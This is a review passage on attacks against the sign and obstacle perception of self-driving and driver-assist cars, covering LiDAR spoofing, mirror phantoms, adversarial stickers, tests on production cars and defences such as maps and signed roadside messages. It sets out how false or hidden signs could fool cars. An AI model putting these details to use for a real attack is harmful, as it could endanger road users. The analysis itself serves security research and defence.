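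In a simulator, Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none of the drives with it. A following car hit the stopped car in all five further drives without the filter, but there were no collisions when the filter was on. The filter removed 98.89% of the phantom's returns at one mirror angle and 98.36% at the other.

An attacker who knows how the filter works might choose a brighter object for the mirror to reflect. The researchers simulated this by making the phantom about twice as bright. Over ten simulated drives, the filter removed 98.63% of the phantom's returns, and the car never stopped. The filter removed less in two other tests, 89.30% on real recordings brightened in software and 81.6% in another set of simulated drives. Bright objects may be hard to find, though. In one recording the mirror reflected a white parked car, and the LiDAR measured only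 13.5% of the background brightness.

An attacker could also place a phantom next to a real person so that the filter deletes the person's returns. In simulation, the attack removed at most 7.2% of those returns.

The filter normally needs at least four scans of a phantom to detect it. In two of the simulated drives at 35 km/h, the phantom appeared in only three scans and the filter missed it. The filter also delays suspicious returns by 0.73 seconds, during which a car at 20 km/h travels 4.1 metres. It does not cover mirrors that hide objects, and the researchers did not test it with curved or moving mirrors, or in rain or fog.

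### Attacks on the camera and LiDAR at once

Fusion helps most when an attacker can deceive only one sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* examines an attacker who uses an infrared projector against the camera and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. The false points must line up with the false picture, so the attacker has to estimate how the two sensors are mounted relative to each other. Both signals must also fall within the same fusion cycle, which lasts about 100 milliseconds with a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time.

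The researchers edited recorded data from the KITTI collection instead of building such a device. They pasted a car or pedestrian into each camera image and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. A trial succeeded if the detector reported the right type of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5, which happened for 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

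The experiment doesn't show how much the camera data mattered. The paper describes a system that attaches image information to each LiDAR point before detection, but the detector, PointPillars, was designed for LiDAR points alone, and the paper reports no run without the pasted picture. If the false points alone would have produced nearly the same rate, the result is weak evidence about fusion.

The false objects also came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, so part of the 85.5% may reflect how well the detector recognises real cars. The experiment assumes that the attacker can faithfully reproduce a real object's returns, which is the hardest part of the attack.

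### Forging the returns of a sign

To make a stop sign projected on a wall pass the gap test, an attacker would have to add returns in front of the wall. The following estimates are inferences that apply the results above to signs.

An attacker would need few false returns to imitate a sign's plate. The LiDAR assumed earlier gets about 61 returns from a stop sign at 50 metres and 15 at 100 metres, far fewer than the 1,000 false points that Sato and colleagues created at 60 km/h. The idea behind the frustum attack also suits signs, because the camera already sees the projected sign and the false returns only have to lie in the same direction, at a distance that gives the sign the right size. To place the plate 5 metres in front of the wall, the false returns would have to arrive 33 nanoseconds before the real ones from the wall.

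However, a small target requires better aim. At 50 metres, a stop sign spans 0.9 degrees and a car 1.8 metres wide spans 2.1 degrees. The attacker also has to replace nearly every return in that area, because any beam he misses still measures the wall, which a solid plate would hide. Software could detect an incomplete forgery by checking for these returns from the wall. On newer LiDARs, random timing would spread the false returns over many metres, so they would no longer form a plate.

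Brightness is less useful for detecting false signs than false cars. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, some defences against injected lasers look for objects with too many bright returns. This can help expose a false car, because car paint normally reflects much less light than an attacker's laser delivers. Genuine signs are as bright as the laser returns, so a very bright false sign would look normal. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two depth maps would not help much either, because a sign covers too little of the image to trigger its alarm.

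The obstacle experiments may also be a poor guide to how a sign check would respond. The version of Apollo that Cao and colleagues attacked in 2019 used a map to discard LiDAR points outside the road before it looked for obstacles, so it would have discarded the points from most roadside signs, real or false. A sign check needs those points, so it would have to process them separately.

A mirror or glass wall can show a driver the reflection of a real stop sign that faces another road. The camera and the LiDAR then both place the sign behind the glass, at the same distance and with the correct size, so comparing the two sensors would reveal no conflict. The sign's sheeting sends light back the way it came, so the sign might produce a strong LiDAR return even after two reflections from the glass. The word "STOP" would be reversed, but a symmetrical sign, such as a no-entry sign, would look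 the same.

MirrorGuard might not remove this reflection, because a bright sign could pass its darkness test. The filter also checks for phantoms mainly between 0.2 and 2.5 metres above the ground, since it is meant to protect against obstacles, and the centre of a stop sign can be at the upper end of that range. An ordinary object reflected in a mirror is less of a concern, because its dim returns would not resemble a sign.

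### Erasing the returns of a genuine sign

Removal attacks are the greater threat to newer LiDARs. If a car obeys only signs that its LiDAR confirms, an attacker can make it drive past a genuine stop sign by removing the sign's LiDAR returns. The attack has no effect on sign recognition in a car that relies on the camera alone for that task.

A car could avoid this problem by rejecting a sign only when it measures a surface behind the sign. It would then still obey a sign whose LiDAR returns had vanished.

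Some removal attacks move returns far away instead of erasing them, and the moved returns could look like a background surface. But Sato and colleagues explain that these attacks depend on the predictable timing of older LiDARs. The mirror that hid the cone is harder to deal with because it replaced the cone's returns with plausible ones from the ground. To hide a sign, though, the mirror would have to stand in front of the plate, and it would probably hide the plate from the camera too.

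Removing a sign would also be conspicuous in the LiDAR data. The 20-degree window in Sato and colleagues' tests is nearly 18 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, so the sign's post and much of the roadside would disappear along with the sign. A car could slow down in response to such a large hole.

Dents are a smaller worry because they stop the software from recognising an object by its shape, and a system that recognises signs in the camera image needs the LiDAR only for their distance. Dents would matter more for a system that also searches for signs in the LiDAR data.

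An attacker who can put up a counterfeit sign does not need to forge LiDAR returns. A board on a post has real depth and reflects the LiDAR's own pulses, so timing randomisation and fingerprinting have no effect. It needs no aiming and works on every passing car. Forging returns is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to project a sign from a distance and leave nothing behind. Putting a bag over a genuine sign is also simpler than erasing it from the sensor data, and hides it from both the camera and the LiDAR.

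## Tests on production cars, and their map and memory checks

A sticker pattern that fools a downloaded neural network may have no effect on a production car, because the carmaker's network is secret and other software decides what reaches the display or the brakes. Only a few teams have tested false signs on production cars, and their results range from no effect to success on almost every run.

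### A piece of black tape

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. Researchers at the security company McAfee reported a better-known case in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They altered a 35 mph sign and tested it on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which read signs with a Mobileye camera.

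The researchers first computed stickers that misled their own webcam-based classifier. Four such stickers also made the Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The team then removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, and found that one strip of black tape about 5 centimetres long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough.

The misreading could also change the car's speed. Double-tapping the cruise-control lever set the speed to the limit the camera had read. In the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee says this seemed possible only with the first version of the feature.

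The tape is weak evidence that computed patterns that work in the laboratory also work outside it. A 3 with a longer middle bar looks more like an 8, and Mobileye told CBS News that the sign could mislead human drivers too. The four computed stickers are better evidence, but plain tape also worked, so computing the patterns may have contributed little.

A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had plans to fix the older system. A McAfee researcher told Fortune (2020) that he thought a real attack was "quite improbable" until cars were truly autonomous.

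### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues ran a much broader test. They borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which four they used or which car gave which result.

The researchers chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign: RP2, from the team behind the 2018 sticker experiment, and two later methods called SIB and FTE. All three had already worked on networks other than the one used to compute the pattern. None of the designers had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. They computed each attack's pattern on two public networks for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, which gave 12 altered signs. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car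 and altered sign. The researchers tested each combination in three drives.

| Car | Signs it reads | Combinations that hid the sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 2 of 12 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives. The other 28 failed on every drive, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The attacks' designers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on unfamiliar research networks.

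Those earlier figures also did not predict which attack would work best. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had misled an unnamed production car in its designers' test, but it failed against all four cars in these tests. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they counted every car sold by all five brands but tested only one model from each of four of them. Models of the same brand may have different cameras and software.

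The team also tested only on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph, the speed limit of the rooftop car park where they worked. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the cars had far more time to find the sign than they would have on a road.

### Signs that a car remembers

The three cars that read speed limits showed a new limit only as they drove past the sign. The camera can no longer see the sign properly by then, so the software must have stored it.

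To find out how long a detected sign stays stored, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where it had been. C1 did not retain the sign in any trial, while C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if it were still there in every trial. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and C2's stop-sign symbol stayed on until the car had passed.

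Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The car stores the sign's type and position until it passes that position, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

Spatial memory makes a genuine sign harder to hide, because the attack has to work whenever the car could store the sign. But it makes a false sign easier to plant, because the car may need to detect it only once, and a phantom shown for a second could still affect the car a minute later.

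The researchers suggest that memory may be a major reason the sticker attacks failed, but their results only partly support this. C1 resisted all six attacks without such memory, and C2, the only car that missed altered signs, has it. The attacks may instead have failed because the carmakers' networks respond to the patterns differently from the public networks used to compute them.

### One approach, frame by frame

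Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stop sign with stickers on it. Its camera takes 20 frames a second and can read a normal stop sign from 50 metres, so it would take 72 frames on the way if the car did not brake. The car stores a sign after reading it in ten frames in a row. (This number is an assumption. The tests show only that one second is long enough.)

The stickers work in the first ten frames, fail in the next twelve and work again in the last fifty:

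| Frames | Distance to the sign | Detector | Car with spatial memory | Car that forgets after one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 50–44 m | Misses the sign | Knows of no sign | Knows of no sign |
| 11–20 | 43–37 m | Reads "stop" | Stores the sign at frame 20 | Starts tracking the sign at frame 20 |
| 21–22 | 36–35 m | Reads "stop" | Keeps the sign | Keeps the sign |
| 23 onwards | Under 35 m | Misses the sign | Brakes from 32 m and stops | Brakes from 32 m, then forgets the sign at 22 m while still doing 42 km/h |

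The detector misses the sign in 60 of the 72 frames, so the attack has a success rate of 83% if each frame counts as a trial. But the car with spatial memory still stops as it should, so the attack fails on this approach.

Suppose a projector casts a false stop sign and the detector accepts it only in frames 11 to 22. The attack succeeds in just 17% of frames, but a car with spatial memory stores the sign and stops for it.

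Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. They divide the approach into stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign:

number of stretches = distance over which the sign is readable / (speed × time needed to store it)

If h is the attack's success rate in one stretch when hiding a sign, and a is its success rate when showing a false one, then over m stretches:

hiding success = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

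false-sign success = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

With five stretches, an attack that hides the sign 80% of the time in each stretch succeeds on only 33% of approaches, while a false sign that works 20% of the time in each stretch succeeds on 67%.

The researchers then printed the older attacks, filmed them outdoors and applied the formulas. RP2 hid a stop sign from the network it was designed for in 56.8% of frames on average, but its success rate over a whole approach, calculated with the formula, was 6.6%. On six other networks, the average for all three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB can also make false stop signs, and its success rate on other networks, calculated with the formula, was 64.2% for false signs and 12.4% for hiding real ones.

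The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the stickers and the light stay the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next. Multiplying the rates therefore makes hiding a sign look harder than it is, and showing a false sign look easier.

The formulas also show how much the low speed in the car park may have mattered. If a car needs a full second to store a sign, an attack that hides the sign in 80% of each stretch would succeed on about 45% of approaches at 50 km/h, but on fewer than 1% at 5 mph.

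Memory also complicates the distance tests. A car may store a false sign at 100 metres, where stereo can hardly separate a sign from the wall behind it. A later measurement at 40 metres would reveal the wall, but this helps only if the software can delete a sign it has already stored. It is also unclear what happens when readings conflict. Wang and colleagues note that if a car reads an altered 30 sign as 80 from far away and as 30 from close up, the outcome depends on whether a newer reading replaces the stored one.

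### When a missed sign changes what the car does

Most of these car tests recorded what appeared on a display. An earlier paper by the same lead author, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), examined what a self-driving car would do next, though only in simulation. The researchers filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each of four networks detected them at each distance. They then applied the same detection rates to a simulated car with a standard tracker and planning software from Baidu's Apollo.

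The simulated car approached the signs at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times for each attack and speed. It stopped every time, even though one attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector.

The 71.2% success rate overstates the stickers' effect. The network, an old version of YOLO, could not find even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres, so frames from further away were almost certain to count as successes for the stickers. Between 10 and 20 metres, the network found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one. A success rate means little unless the study also reports how often the system misses unaltered signs.

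The researchers identified two weaknesses in the attacks. The designers had optimised the patterns equally for large and small images of the sign, but the sign appears small in the camera image for most of the approach. The number of frames at a given image size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, so a camera records about four times as many frames with the sign 20 pixels wide as with the sign 40 pixels wide. The designers had also ignored braking distance, although hiding the sign no longer matters once a car is too close to stop in time.

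After they corrected both, one attack on a newer YOLO network succeeded in 62.3% of frames, up from 41.0%, and the car drove through the stop sign at 35 mph in every run, up from none. At 25 mph it did so in only 10% of runs, even with a further adjustment to the pattern. A slower car can begin braking closer to the sign, where the stickers work less well. This is another reason to think that tests at walking pace underestimate hiding attacks.

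The simulated car had no spatial memory, and its tracker deleted any sign that went undetected for a set number of frames. A car like C2 might therefore have stopped in some of the runs that ended in a violation. The attackers also had full knowledge of the detection network, which they would not have with a production car.

### Attacks that did work on production cars

Two later attacks succeeded far more often. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested their retroreflective patches on a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note, both 2024 models, with a Japanese 30 km/h sign. They drove each car towards the sign 20 times at 5 km/h. Without a patch, the Yaris recognised the sign in 95% of runs and the e-Note in 90%. With one, the rates fell to 40% and 25%. In the examples shown, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50, and the e-Note displayed 60.

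The team therefore reports success rates of 60% and 75%. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, since the cars also missed the normal sign in 5% and 10% of runs. The sample is also small. With 12 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

Even so, this clearly differs from the sticker attacks, which never hid a speed limit from C2, C3 or C4. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the patch gets past the cars' memory because the headlights keep it bright throughout the approach. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies also used different cars, signs and lighting.

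The other attack shows a false sign. Ma and colleagues placed their disguised pictures of signs in front of two unnamed production cars and to one side, and drove past ten times in each arrangement. The pictures imitated a 5 km/h limit and a "children crossing" warning, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. After each run, the researchers moved the car away until the sign had cleared from its memory, so that one success could not count twice.

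The high rate fits the prediction that showing a car a false sign is easier than hiding a genuine one, but does not prove it, because the pictures also transferred unusually well between research networks. The test covered two sign types on two cars, and a dashboard warning does not mean that either car would have slowed down.

None of these tests shows why a car failed, because the software is secret. Manufacturers can also change the software in an update, so each result applies only to the version tested.

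### The painted wall

The best-known comparison between a camera-only car and one with LiDAR used a painted wall rather than a traffic sign. In March 2025, the engineer and YouTube presenter Mark Rober published a video in which he drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a wall painted to look like the road behind it. The Tesla drove through the wall, while a car with a Luminar LiDAR stopped in front of it.

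Critics pointed out that Rober had used Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving software. The footage also appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact, which raised the question of whether it had been in control. Others objected to Luminar's involvement because the company had an interest in the result. Another YouTube presenter, Kyle Paul, later repeated the wall test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y again failed to stop, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped.

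The video shows that a camera-only car can mistake a picture for open road, and Paul's test suggests that newer versions may do better. Neither is much evidence of how a car would respond to a false sign. At 50 metres, the LiDAR assumed earlier would get about 1,200 returns from a wall 3 metres high and 3 metres wide, compared with 61 from a stop sign, and the car only has to notice that something solid is in its way. A car that stops for a painted wall might still obey a speed limit painted on a wall beside the road.

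A fair comparison would drive a camera-only production car and one with LiDAR past the same false signs, at the same speed and in the same light. No such trial appears to have been published. One obstacle is that many of the vehicles that rely most on LiDAR are robotaxis, which researchers cannot easily rent and drive themselves.

### Maps

A well-made counterfeit and a genuine sign that someone has moved pass every distance test, so a car needs other evidence to reject them. Wang and colleagues inadvertently tested this in their control runs, when they put up ordinary, unaltered signs on the roof of a car park. No road authority had placed signs there and no map would have listed them, so they were in effect counterfeit or moved signs. All four cars recognised them in all 15 runs, and nothing in the cars rejected them.

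The result does not show that the cars never use maps. A car may use its camera where the map has no information but give priority to the map on a public road. Wang and colleagues searched manuals and websites for evidence that cars combine the two, and found none for 12 of the 13 brands that read signs. Tsuruoka and colleagues cite this as evidence that the 12 brands rely exclusively on cameras, which goes further than the original finding, because a manual may not mention the map even if the car uses one.

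A map check compares the sign with what the map lists for that stretch of road. If the map gives a limit of 50 and the camera reads 80, the car can keep to 50. If someone moves a stop sign from a junction to the open road, a map could reveal both the missing sign and the unexpected one. The map's limit would also have conflicted with McAfee's 85 mph sign. Fortune reported in 2020 that manufacturers were adding map data for such checks.

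The main weakness of map checks is that maps go out of date. Last month's map will lack any stop sign put up yesterday, whether genuine or counterfeit, and because false signs are so rare, nearly all the signs missing from the map will be genuine. Position errors can also lead the car to check a sign against the wrong road, since a motorway may run only a few metres from a service road with a much lower limit.

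Tsuruoka and colleagues consider maps impractical as a defence because detailed maps are expensive, have limited coverage, are updated with a delay and lack temporary signs. These objections apply most strongly to the detailed maps that robotaxis use. Many ordinary navigation maps include speed limits, and even a rough map would be enough for a car to question an 85 mph sign on a 35 mph road.

Carmakers can keep maps more up to date by collecting sign readings from customers' cars, but in principle this creates a new weakness. If a counterfeit sign stands for several weeks and hundreds of cars report it, the software may add it to the map. Later cars that check the sign against the map would then find a match.

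### Lane relevance

A sign can be genuine and still not apply to the car. An exit lane's speed limit does not apply to the main road, and in some European countries trucks carry round plates on the back that show their own maximum speed. The Qualcomm system of Lazar and colleagues has a relevance classifier that lets the software that runs after it ignore such signs.

This helps against both pictures on vehicles and signs that face another road. A counterfeiter can defeat it by putting the sign where a genuine one would stand. Software could also look for a reason for the sign, such as a junction or a painted stop line near a stop sign. It would then treat a stop sign on an open stretch of road as suspicious, but a road worker may have a good reason to hold one up there. Lazar and colleagues did not test the classifier with planted signs.

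### The European rules on speed assistance

Since July 2024, every new car registered in the European Union has had to have intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or gently holds the car back. Drivers can override it. The law lets carmakers take the limit from cameras, maps, signals from the roadside or a combination of these.

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958, which sets out the detailed rules, includes a drive on real roads to check how often the system has the right speed limit. This test rewards carmakers for combining a camera with a map, because each covers some of the other's mistakes. But it only covers the signs that are normally there, so a system could do very well and still accept every counterfeit.

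Drivers can override a false low limit by pressing the accelerator, which limits the harm. The override is less useful against a false high limit. If a counterfeit 90 replaces a limit of 30, the system stops warning, and a driver who was relying on the warning may not notice.

### Signed messages from the roadside

A transmitter beside the road can send a sign's content, position, direction and period of validity by radio. The road authority adds a digital signature, a number computed from the message with a secret key. The car checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message. Nobody without the secret key can sign a new message.

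A signed message lets a car check whether the authority issued the instruction, which no distance measurement can do. Because the message includes a position, an attacker who records it at one place and replays it at another should gain nothing. Roadworks trailers on some German and Austrian motorways already broadcast signed warnings to cars that can receive them. These projects show that the messages can reach cars in traffic, but not that a car will reject a false sign.

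Rejecting every unconfirmed sign would be unsafe today, because most genuine signs have no transmitter and the car would ignore them. Even if every sign had one, an attacker could jam the radio and make the car reject a genuine stop sign, much as a removal attack erases a sign's LiDAR returns. A stolen transmitter would also produce valid signatures until the authority cancelled its key.

### Codes in the sheeting

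A sign can also carry proof that it is genuine. The materials company 3M developed sign sheeting with a code that is invisible to people but readable by an infrared camera, and tried such signs in roadworks on the I-75 motorway in Michigan from 2017. The trial was meant to help cars read signs, not to catch counterfeits.

A code that fits on a sign may be too small for the camera to read before the car has to brake. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long and needs a grid of 23 by 23 light and dark cells, even without error correction. If the camera needs three pixels across each cell, the code has to appear 69 pixels wide. With the camera assumed earlier, a code as wide as a 0.75 metre sign appears that large only within 22 metres, but a car at 50 km/h has to start braking at 32 metres.

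A short serial number would be readable from further away, and the car could look it up in a list of authorised signs and their positions. A moved sign would then fail the check. An attacker could still copy the number, but the copy would pass only near the original sign, where it would be of little use unless the attacker also changed the sign's message. To catch that, the list would also have to include each sign's meaning, which would make it a map that has to be kept up to date.

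Any infrared code also requires a camera without an infrared filter, the kind that infrared lamps can attack. Dirt and snow would hide the code, and older signs would lack it for many years.

### Temporary roadworks signs

Roadworks are difficult for all of these checks because a genuine temporary sign has many of the features of a counterfeit. It stands on a portable frame, may have appeared an hour ago, and is meant to differ from the map.

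| Check | Counterfeit limit of 40 on an 80 road | Genuine roadworks limit of 40 on the same road |
|---|---|---|
| Stored map | Disagrees | Disagrees until someone updates the map |
| Lane relevance | Accepts it if it faces the lane | Accepts it if it faces the lane |
| Signed message | Finds none | Confirms it if the crew has a transmitter, otherwise finds none |
| Code in the sheeting | Finds none, or a copied one | Confirms it only if the crew has registered the new position |

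Only the last two checks can distinguish the two signs, and both depend on what the road crew does. On a large motorway site, the trailer that carries the sign can also carry the transmitter, but a crew closing a lane at night around a burst water main may have only a sign plate and a stand.

If a speed limit sign is doubtful, the car can keep to the lower of the two speeds. Stop signs and lane closures are harder to handle, because stopping for a false sign on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and ignoring a real one can send the car into workers behind it. A car could slow early, look for cones, workers and barriers, and hand the decision to the driver or a remote operator if the scene remains unclear. An attacker can put out cones too, but would then have to fake a whole roadworks site instead of a single sign.
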